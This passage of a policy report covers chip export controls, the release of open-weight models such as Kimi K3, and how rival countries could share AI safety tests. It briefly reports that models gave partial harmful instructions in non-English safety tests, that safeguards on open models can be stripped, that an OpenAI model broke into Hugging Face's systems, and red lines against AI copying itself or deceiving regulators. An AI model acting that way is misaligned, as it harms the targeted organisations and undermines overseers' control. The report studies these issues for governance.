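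On balance, this helps the critics of chip controls. If a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders thought, a developer needs fewer smuggled or domestic chips to train one. Anthropic has long campaigned for the controls, so it had no obvious reason to make this point unless it was true.

An outside estimate gives an idea of the size of the effect. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A developer whose training compute falls by a factor of k then needs

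ln k / ln 6 years

of further progress to reach the same capability. Losing half its compute would cost it between four and five months, and losing nine-tenths would cost about 15. This assumes that the developer keeps up with the best methods, which becomes harder if it has few chips for research.

Supporters of the controls can cite Kaplan, who also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and a laboratory with few chips can run fewer. If he is right, total computing power matters more than the size of the largest cluster. The November rule is better at limiting the largest cluster than total computing power, since a company can still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres.

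### Who bears the cost

Supporters think keeping America ahead justifies the drawbacks. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect the American lead. Whether a longer lead would make AI safer depends on how those ahead use it.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay opposing the controls put their cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and warned that the loss would reduce their research budgets. It gave no calculation. Demand from other customers can make up for some lost Chinese sales. After the November rule, Asian data centres began approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A fall of that size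 is consistent with some loss of Chinese demand but not with a collapse, and it could have other causes. If American developers rent the chips instead, the rule will give them more computing power as well as slowing their Chinese rivals.

China has also retaliated. According to the essay, by May 2025 it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, which disrupted production at electric car makers and other companies that had no part in the dispute.

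Countries caught between the United States and China have less choice. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, which was blacklisted along with Megaspeed, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Malaysia has since decided to alert its data centres to the blacklisted companies. Washington has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia and Thailand therefore have to police contracts between foreign companies or risk losing hardware that local businesses need.

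The exemption for American companies makes this harder to accept, since it favours American cloud providers in countries that want some computing power of their own. It may also make Chinese chips more attractive there, once China can make enough to export them.

The government's main justification is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that models trained on rented chips could help an adversary develop weapons, spy or carry out cyberattacks. The Cairo Review objects that no military-linked Chinese company would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. That is a fair point about running a model, but a civilian company can train one abroad on ordinary data and bring the weights home. The armed forces could then use them without any foreign cloud.

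### How to tell whether it works

The rule will be hard to judge before 17 February, when the period for existing data centres ends. After that, the number of licences granted will be an early sign of how strictly the rule is applied. If the Commerce Department approves most applications, Chinese progress will be weak evidence of what a strict control could do.

If the controls work, several leading Chinese developers, not only Moonshot, should start releasing flagship models less often and fall further behind on private tests. Blackwell chips should also cost much more to rent inside China than elsewhere, because a small difference would mean smugglers were supplying them easily. The controls are failing if releases continue on schedule or a model trained on Chinese chips comes close to the frontier.

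Slower Chinese progress would not by itself show that the rule worked, because American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Training compute can help separate the two causes. Outsiders can estimate it for open-weight models with the formula C ≈ 6ND, because the number of parameters (N) is public and developers often report the number of training tokens (D). If Chinese developers start using less compute to train their models, they are probably short of chips. If they use more but their models still fall behind, reduced access to American models' outputs is a more likely cause. If they use less but their models fall no further behind, the controls have kept chips from them without slowing their progress.

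## Deciding on the release and use of open-weight models

Chip controls may delay a model, but they cannot recall it once its weights are public. Access to an open-weight model depends on two decisions. The developer, or the government it answers to, decides whether to release the weights, and other governments then decide whether people in their countries may use them. Release makes the model available to everyone, including criminals, while a national ban on use mainly affects people who obey the law.

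### What release makes irreversible

Developers and governments can reverse decisions about a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). By early July it had lifted the controls, as FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes. Both steps worked because customers used the models through services that Anthropic could switch off and on.

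Nobody could withdraw Kimi K3 from circulation. Moonshot could delete the files it posted on Hugging Face, but other people's copies would still work. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Someone with a one-gigabit internet connection can download them in about three and a half hours and keep them on an ordinary hard drive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says users can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards fairly easily. The developer cannot fix those altered copies.

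K3's size limits who can run it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for a laptop. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the weights. At the late November price of $7.19 an hour per chip, it would rent for about $58 an hour. A criminal group could afford that, but it would need a company willing to rent it the server, and governments can regulate such companies. Regulating them wouldn't limit the use of smaller models that run on hardware people already own.

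One country can do little on its own to limit the capabilities of open-weight models, because developers in other countries can still release theirs. If the US government had stopped American companies from releasing weights in April 2026, the three best open models would still have been available, since all three were Chinese. A Chinese ban would have had more effect, but Chinese weights already released would have stayed in circulation while developers elsewhere caught up.

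The Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption would have expanded to more closed models whenever a developer anywhere released a better open one.

### The preparation window

According to Clark, UK AISI warned in July that defenders had a "short window to prepare" before the latest hacking skills might become available without safeguards. Adding open models' lag behind closed models to a closed model's release date gives a rough estimate of when the window ends. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a big jump in hacking ability in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model with similar ability should have become available to download between August and November 2026. With the lag of six to ten months that UK AISI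 measured for most of 2025, this would happen between October 2026 and February 2027.

The first forecast seems to have come true in part. K3's weights were released on 27 July, but K3 was not yet at April's level, since it wrote no full exploits for the 41 browser flaws in the joint British and American test. An American developer later reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If the report is right, the lag for this skill was five months, near the short end of the range, though a test that outsiders could check would be better evidence.

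RANE had already described GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. But finding a flaw is only the first step towards exploiting it, and GLM-5.2 also wrote no full exploits in the joint test. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a whole network, which suggests a longer lag for such attacks.

Whether the window is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. They are ready in time if

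L − a ≥ f + i,

where L is the lag, a is how long they wait for access to the closed model, f is the time they need to find and fix flaws, and i is the time users take to install the fixes. Suppose the lag is five months, and finding and installing fixes take two months each. An organisation with access from the first day finishes with a month to spare. One that waits two months for access finishes a month late.

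For some dangers, no realistic lag would give defenders enough time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but that defending against it would take years even in the best case. A seven-month lag might therefore make it acceptable to release a model that is good at hacking, but not one that is equally good at designing viruses.

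### Kimi K3 and the open letter

From 16 July, Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service. This gave UK AISI and CAISI time to test it before the weights came out, but neither agency had the power to delay the release. Moonshot published the weights four days after the agencies' report.

K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, with conditions for some businesses, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding. Willison (2026) points out that a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12-month period. The $20 million threshold covers all revenue, so a cloud company with sales of $25 million would need an agreement even if K3 brought in only $10,000. Interconnected calls this threshold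 "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff doesn't need an agreement.

These terms protect Moonshot's income, but they won't deter an attacker, who can ignore them. The American data company Databricks offers Kimi models to its customers and also forbids those customers to train competing models on the outputs. American developers accuse Moonshot of breaking the same kind of rule.

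Within days of K3's launch, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) summarises the ideas that officials had discussed over the previous year:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List
- publishing official warnings about the security of their models
- allowing American companies to use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks
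- using powers over supply chains against Chinese open models, an idea that officials worried about innovation had blocked

Adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List would do less than its supporters might hope. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes this as a way to block American access to the companies' technology, but the list restricts what a company can receive, not what others can download from it. Americans still use models from Z.ai, which is already on the list.

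The reports of a possible ban led about 25 companies and investors, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, to publish an open letter on 24 July, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

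The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. For example, Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence after an OpenAI model broke into its systems in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents them out.

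Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war and repression. In his view, that danger does not depend on whether the weights are public or whether American businesses use them. He also worries about misuse, but doubts that a ban on business use would help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

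The two sides therefore agree that a ban would be a mistake, but disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories draw on experience with open-source software, where many people can find and repair the same flaw. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit, especially in biology. Both could be right, because a software company can send a fix to millions of users within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

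Amodei's proposal could also affect competition. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Applying the tests equally to closed models and exempting weaker models, as Amodei suggests, would reduce that risk. But a large company could still pay for the tests and wait for the results more easily than a startup.

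### What Washington and Beijing have done since

The United States has not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List over distillation either. The American response consisted of technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases and efforts to strengthen American open models. The November chip rule restricts Chinese developers' access to computing power, but not the use of their models. Anysphere's talk of phasing out Chinese models suggests that political pressure may still have some of the effects of a ban.

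The Chinese government has moved closer to controlling releases. In July the Ministry of Commerce consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Customers abroad could still have used the models as a service. That month President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads this as a sign that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

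On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft treats different kinds of access differently:

| Kind of access | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
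|---|---|
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open releases or papers | Not covered |
| New open-source releases that contain restricted technology | Simplified or automatic licensing |
| Running a model with restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered, with simplified licensing for Chinese companies' own data centres |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Export prohibited |

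The last row comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft leaves out technology that is already public, an acknowledgment that a government cannot undo a release.

The public could comment on the draft rules until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

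Chinese companies have differed on whether to release weights. Moonshot had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, but Meituan released those of LongCat-2.5 in November. Moonshot may have been responding to the government, but it also has a commercial reason to wait, because other companies can use published weights to compete with its own service.

### Comparing the options

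Governments have six main options for open-weight models.

| Option | What it can achieve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds dangerous skills while the developer can still hold back the weights | Can delay harmless models; needs the developer's consent or its home government's authority |
| Early access for defenders | Gives them longer to fix flaws | Someone has to choose the defenders, and small organisations may miss out |
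| Limits on government purchases | Keep distrusted models out of official systems | Do not affect private users or attackers |
| Rules for hosting companies | Allow checks on people who rent chips to run large models | Miss small models, private servers and hosts abroad |
| Bans on use | Reduce dependence on foreign developers | Honest companies lose cheap models, while attackers keep them |
| Support for domestic open models | Gives companies an alternative to foreign models | Expensive, and a stronger open model also helps attackers |

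Testing before release and early access for defenders are the best options against misuse, because they take effect before the weights are released, which can't be undone. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body that would examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. The tests would be voluntary at first and could later be required by law. If every open developer waited 30 days, a four-month lag would become five months, giving defenders about a quarter more time. The K3 assessment took only a week, so useful tests can be done within 30 days. Testers would also need to examine an open model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

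An American testing requirement would not delay a Chinese company that releases weights from Beijing. Amodei therefore argues that testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

A developer can give defenders early access without such an agreement, and Anthropic did so alone for Mythos Preview. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, but this gap was much less useful to defenders because it was short and attackers could use the service too.

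After release, hosting companies are the most practical point of control for very large models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could require companies that rent out large servers to check their customers' identities and respond to signs of an attack. These requirements would become less effective as developers fit the same skills into smaller models.

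A ban on using Chinese models makes more sense as protection against dependence than against hacking. It could protect businesses from a supplier that Beijing might order to stop sharing new versions. But some large users, such as DoorDash, expect that they could replace most of their Chinese models quickly. For many businesses, having a replacement ready would therefore be cheaper than giving up the models now. Governments have more reason to be strict about their own sensitive systems, where limits on purchases are enough.

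Support for domestic open models could also reduce dependence. The letter's signatories want the US government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to fund shared data and evaluation tools. But if the resulting models are better than the best Chinese ones, American support will give defenders less time. A government could reduce this risk by requiring models built with public money to pass safety tests before release.

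### Why other countries choose open models

Nobody has a full count of how widely people use open models, because developers may receive no data from copies on private servers. Partial figures, such as the more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, show strong demand for Chinese models. *U.S. Anthropic ban opens door for open-source AI, particularly from China* cites a ranking in which the four most-used models in one week of June came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. It also says that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries, where users see them as a good compromise between price and performance. Neither the number of derivatives nor the ranking shows how much any one country uses Chinese models, and a derivative may have hardly any users.

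Price is a weaker reason to run the largest models privately. Renting the eight-chip server for K3 all year would cost about $500,000. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, so the same money would buy about 168 billion of them, or 460 million a day, before counting the cost of output. A small ministry is unlikely to use that much, so it would save money with a hosted service or a smaller model.

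Independence is a better reason to use open-weight models. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable in June, a foreign company that had built a product on the model could not simply move it to another supplier, as users of an open model can. OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out, according to Willison. A country can therefore get much of the benefit of open weights without owning a data centre, if it can choose between hosts under different governments.

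Washington wants foreigners to adopt American AI, but it is also considering how tightly to control access to the country's best models. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists both among the main questions for American policy. The two aims can conflict, because each sudden restriction gives foreign buyers another reason to choose an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.

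The independence is only partial. K3 needs advanced chips, and almost all of the suitable ones come from American companies. Beijing could also restrict later versions. And a government that runs an open model itself has to provide the monitoring and account checks that a closed model's developer normally handles.

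## Building tests and standards that rivals can share

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models tested for safety, including those built in China. Governments would then have to rely on results from testers in other countries, which even allies have found hard. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave one model the same set of school mathematics questions, and the model's scores differed by up to 6.5 points.

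A shared test takes five steps. For attacks on company networks, they might look like this:

1. **Agree on a risk.** Governments name a specific danger, such as AI that can break into a company's network without human help.
2. **Define a threshold.** "Completes a simulated 32-step attack in at least two of ten attempts" is something testers can measure. "Has strong hacking skills" is not.
3. **Write the test.** Experts build the simulated network and fix the software tools and the token limit.
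4. **Run it in each country.** A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Testers send it tasks and receive its outputs, so the weights never move.
5. **Compare results.** Testers exchange scores, settings and margins of error, but keep the attack methods and full records to themselves.

Some disagreement at the last step is only chance. If two testers each give a model n tasks, and the model has a probability p of solving each one, then 95 percent of the time their success rates will differ by less than about

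1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If two testers each run a model that has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, chance alone will rarely make their scores differ by more than 14 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, the figure is about four. A larger difference suggests that the testers did something differently.

### What sharing gives away

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

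Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI research that could pass a similar test. They assessed four areas of research against four risks: that cooperation makes AI more capable everywhere, helps a rival catch up, exposes other national secrets, or gives a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

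| Area | What rivals would share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as safety frameworks | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | The same tools speed up ordinary AI development |
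| Evaluations | Tests and the methods for running them | Testers reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, but did not advise against cooperating on the other two. Their ranking is expert judgement, and differences within an area can matter more than differences between areas.

Rivals could safely share a standard form for reporting test results. It would list the model version, the instructions, the number of attempts and the token limit. Filling it in would not show anyone how to build a better model or require access to a rival's computers, and testers could leave out the test tasks.

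A joint test of whether AI can attack power grids is much riskier. A realistic test would require each country to describe the weak points of its own grid. The testers would also have to show each other how they get the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can be useful in products. Telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Finally, anyone trying to build an AI for attacking grids could use a good test to measure their progress. The two countries could still agree on a threshold and a reporting form, and then each write its own secret tasks.

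To share tests, rivals also need to worry about the same risks. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents, for example, treat unreliable systems and a lack of transparency towards users as problems. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Even where the wording is similar, the two governments might set different thresholds.

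### What the testing network has learned

The main experience with joint testing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it about a year later. It has published three joint exercises.

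#### One model, three scores

In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) gives their results.

| Tester | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, final result | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
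| United Kingdom | — | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | — | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the teams fixed these differences.

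The difference in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. If governments had agreed on a limit of 80 points, the model would have exceeded it in the American test and stayed below it in the other two. Nobody could have seen this problem from the margins of error, because the British and American ones were less than half a point. When a test is meant to detect danger, the highest valid score is the most useful one, since attackers also look for the instructions that work best.

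#### Ten languages

In February 2025 Singapore led a test of whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and tricks for getting around safeguards. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged the answers, and people in each participating institute checked its judgements.

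Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than 10 to 15 percent. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. An English-only test would have missed this. But most results came from a single run, and only a few people checked each language.

#### AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led the work on hacking, and the United States did not take part. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed about 40 percent of the English safety tasks. The best result in any language was 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. The few best combinations of model and risk reached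 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier conversation tests. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

The marking was also unreliable. One judge model disagreed with human markers in 23 percent of cases and the other in 28 percent, and both were too lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed. A country could therefore report that a model lacks a dangerous skill when the test was partly faulty.

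According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the exercise, the institutes cared less about these scores than about learning how to test agents. They also hid which model had which score. That makes it easier to cooperate, but regulators can't act on a dangerous result without knowing which model produced it.

#### Who runs the tests

Members that take part have different amounts of control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth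 does not fully explain the division of work. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

This arrangement can work among friendly countries, but a rival would have little reason to trust results from a test that someone else designed, ran and scored. A test shared with China would therefore need Chinese testers to run the models themselves.

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The British and American test of Kimi K3 a year later involved only two of the network's ten members. The network has instead concentrated on common methods, and it completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

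Members have found it harder to agree on what to publish. In February 2026 they agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open how much to reveal about dangerous skills, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Canada's institute later proposed "selective disclosure", in which testers would publish their aims and methods but withhold material such as hacking tasks, data on biological weapons and successful ways around safeguards.

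### Where China stands

China does not belong to the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as left out from the start. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies that advise on industrial policy. CnAISDA brings together existing organisations, whereas UK AISI is a single government body with its own testers.

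CnAISDA is interested in shared tests. In July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and how countries could recognise one another's standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. The computer scientist Andrew Yao told them that trust requires open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, but the institute reported no agreement.

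Membership would be politically difficult. In February, CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network, and Chinese members would presumably do the same for China's. But Chinese testers could start without joining. The prompts from the ten-language exercise and the weights of the two models are public. CnAISDA could repeat the Mandarin part, publish its settings and compare its scores with those of Singapore and Australia, which both ran it. This would give away almost nothing and show whether testers on both sides can get the same result.

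### Which forum could set a standard

The network can develop methods, but agreeing on acceptable risk is a political decision. Several forums might make it.

| Forum | Members | Powers over developers | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Nine countries and the EU | None | Three joint tests and a guide to best practice |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None; developers take part voluntarily | Principles and a code of conduct from 2023, and a form for companies to report on their practices |
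| United Nations | Almost every country | None; General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding | A 2024 resolution, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Brazil | None reported | A founding agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20, which includes the US, China and the EU | None so far | Four proposed guardrails |

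The G7 can be relatively specific because its members have similar political systems, but it leaves out China. The UN includes everyone, and China co-sponsored the American-led resolution there in 2024, which shows that the two governments can agree on general aims. The UN's scientific panel can also help them agree on the evidence, but it does not test models or decide when one is too dangerous.

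China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. China presents it differently. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At a conference in Shanghai the next day, he argued that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

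None of the founding members named in these reports belongs to the testing network. They may have joined the organisation for reasons that have little to do with testing. At the same conference, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which would mainly interest countries with few specialists. If the organisation later adopts technical standards, many governments could follow them without having taken part in the network's work.

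On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact for Britain's year as president of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can control AI and tell when it is going wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
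- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of criminals

UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both.

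Britain weakens the proposal by asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not yet require at home. It is seeking international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law would not bind Moonshot or most of OpenAI's work, but it would give other governments a working example to copy.

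### What scientists have agreed

Scientists can be more specific than governments because they speak only for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers, mostly from China and Western countries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

Participants at the first meeting, at Ditchley in England in 2023, called for coordinated international action. In Beijing in 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its regulators. At a third meeting, in Venice later that year, they identified ways of checking developers' claims as a subject the two sides could work on together.

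These statements are not binding, but they name dangers that experts in both countries take seriously, which is part of the first step in building a shared test. Governments have since supported a similar exercise, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024), which drew on experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN. The report summarised research and left policy decisions to governments, which probably made it easier to support.

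### How a shared standard can fail

A standard can be so vague that everyone passes. For example, the red line on copying leaves unclear whether an engineer who tells an agent to start as many helpers as it needs has approved every copy. A testable version would specify who must approve copying, for which computers and for how long. The Manchester Compact's call for "independent experts" needs similar detail, because an expert who depends on a developer for access, money or permission to publish is only partly independent.

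Developers can also train for the test. Open-weight models already look much closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. Sharing a secret test with more governments makes leaks more likely, and a government might pass the tasks to its own companies.

Each country could instead write secret tasks and use an open-weight model to compare their difficulty. Suppose the open model solves 50 percent of country A's tasks and 40 percent of country B's. Its odds are 1 on A's test and 0.67 on B's. If a closed model solves 80 percent of A's tasks, its odds are 4, four times the open model's. Under the formula CAISI uses, that ratio should be the same on B's test if the tasks within each test are about equally hard, so the closed model's odds there should be 4 × 0.67, or about 2.7, a success rate of 73 percent. If B measures only 50 percent on a large test, the two countries should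 look for a difference in their setups or for signs that the developer had seen A's tasks.

Lack of access is a more basic problem, since neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over a closed model. The network's first two exercises used only open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's permission. UK AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, although its work could later lead to formal standards.

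Support for compulsory testing is growing. In September 2026 Australia joined a call by 22 countries for mandatory checks before launch, independent evaluation and the sharing of data on serious incidents. But the declaration sets no common rules or penalties, according to Darth Sahara's *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) also argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for countries to align their tests. Alignment would benefit Microsoft, which would have to pass one set of tests instead of several, but avoiding duplicate tests is also a good reason for countries to do it.

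Rival forums could adopt competing standards. China's test of forbidden content and a Western test of a model's hacking ability measure different things. If passing either one earned a "safe AI" certificate, a developer could choose the easier test and advertise the certificate in third countries. Countries can also use standards to protect their markets. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese companies using international telecommunications standards to their own advantage, but consider such misuse the exception. Two blocs could limit the damage by keeping separate rules on content and agreeing on a few tests for dangers that threaten both.

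### When to trust a foreign tester

A regulator can trust some kinds of foreign evidence much more than others.

| What the foreign tester reports | What a regulator could reasonably do |
|---|---|
| The model carried out a dangerous task | Repeat the task and act if it works |
| The model reached a certain score | Use the score if the model version, settings and records come with it |
| The model failed a dangerous task | Treat this as weak evidence until its own testers have also tried |
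| The model is safe enough to release | Look at the evidence, but make its own decision |

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. One successful attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, whoever ran the test, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave poor instructions, used a faulty simulation or wanted the model to pass. A regulator should therefore ask for a random sample of the failed attempts and rerun some of them. It should also find out who paid the tester and whether the developer could block publication.

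Companies have their own reasons to be careful, because a test can produce valuable training data and American developers are already accusing Chinese ones of covert distillation. UK AISI's main hacking test has 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so it could produce as many as 875 million tokens of a model's work. A developer could reasonably let a foreign tester send tasks and see the scores, but release only a few full records. It would also want a ban on training with the results and a fixed period for the test.

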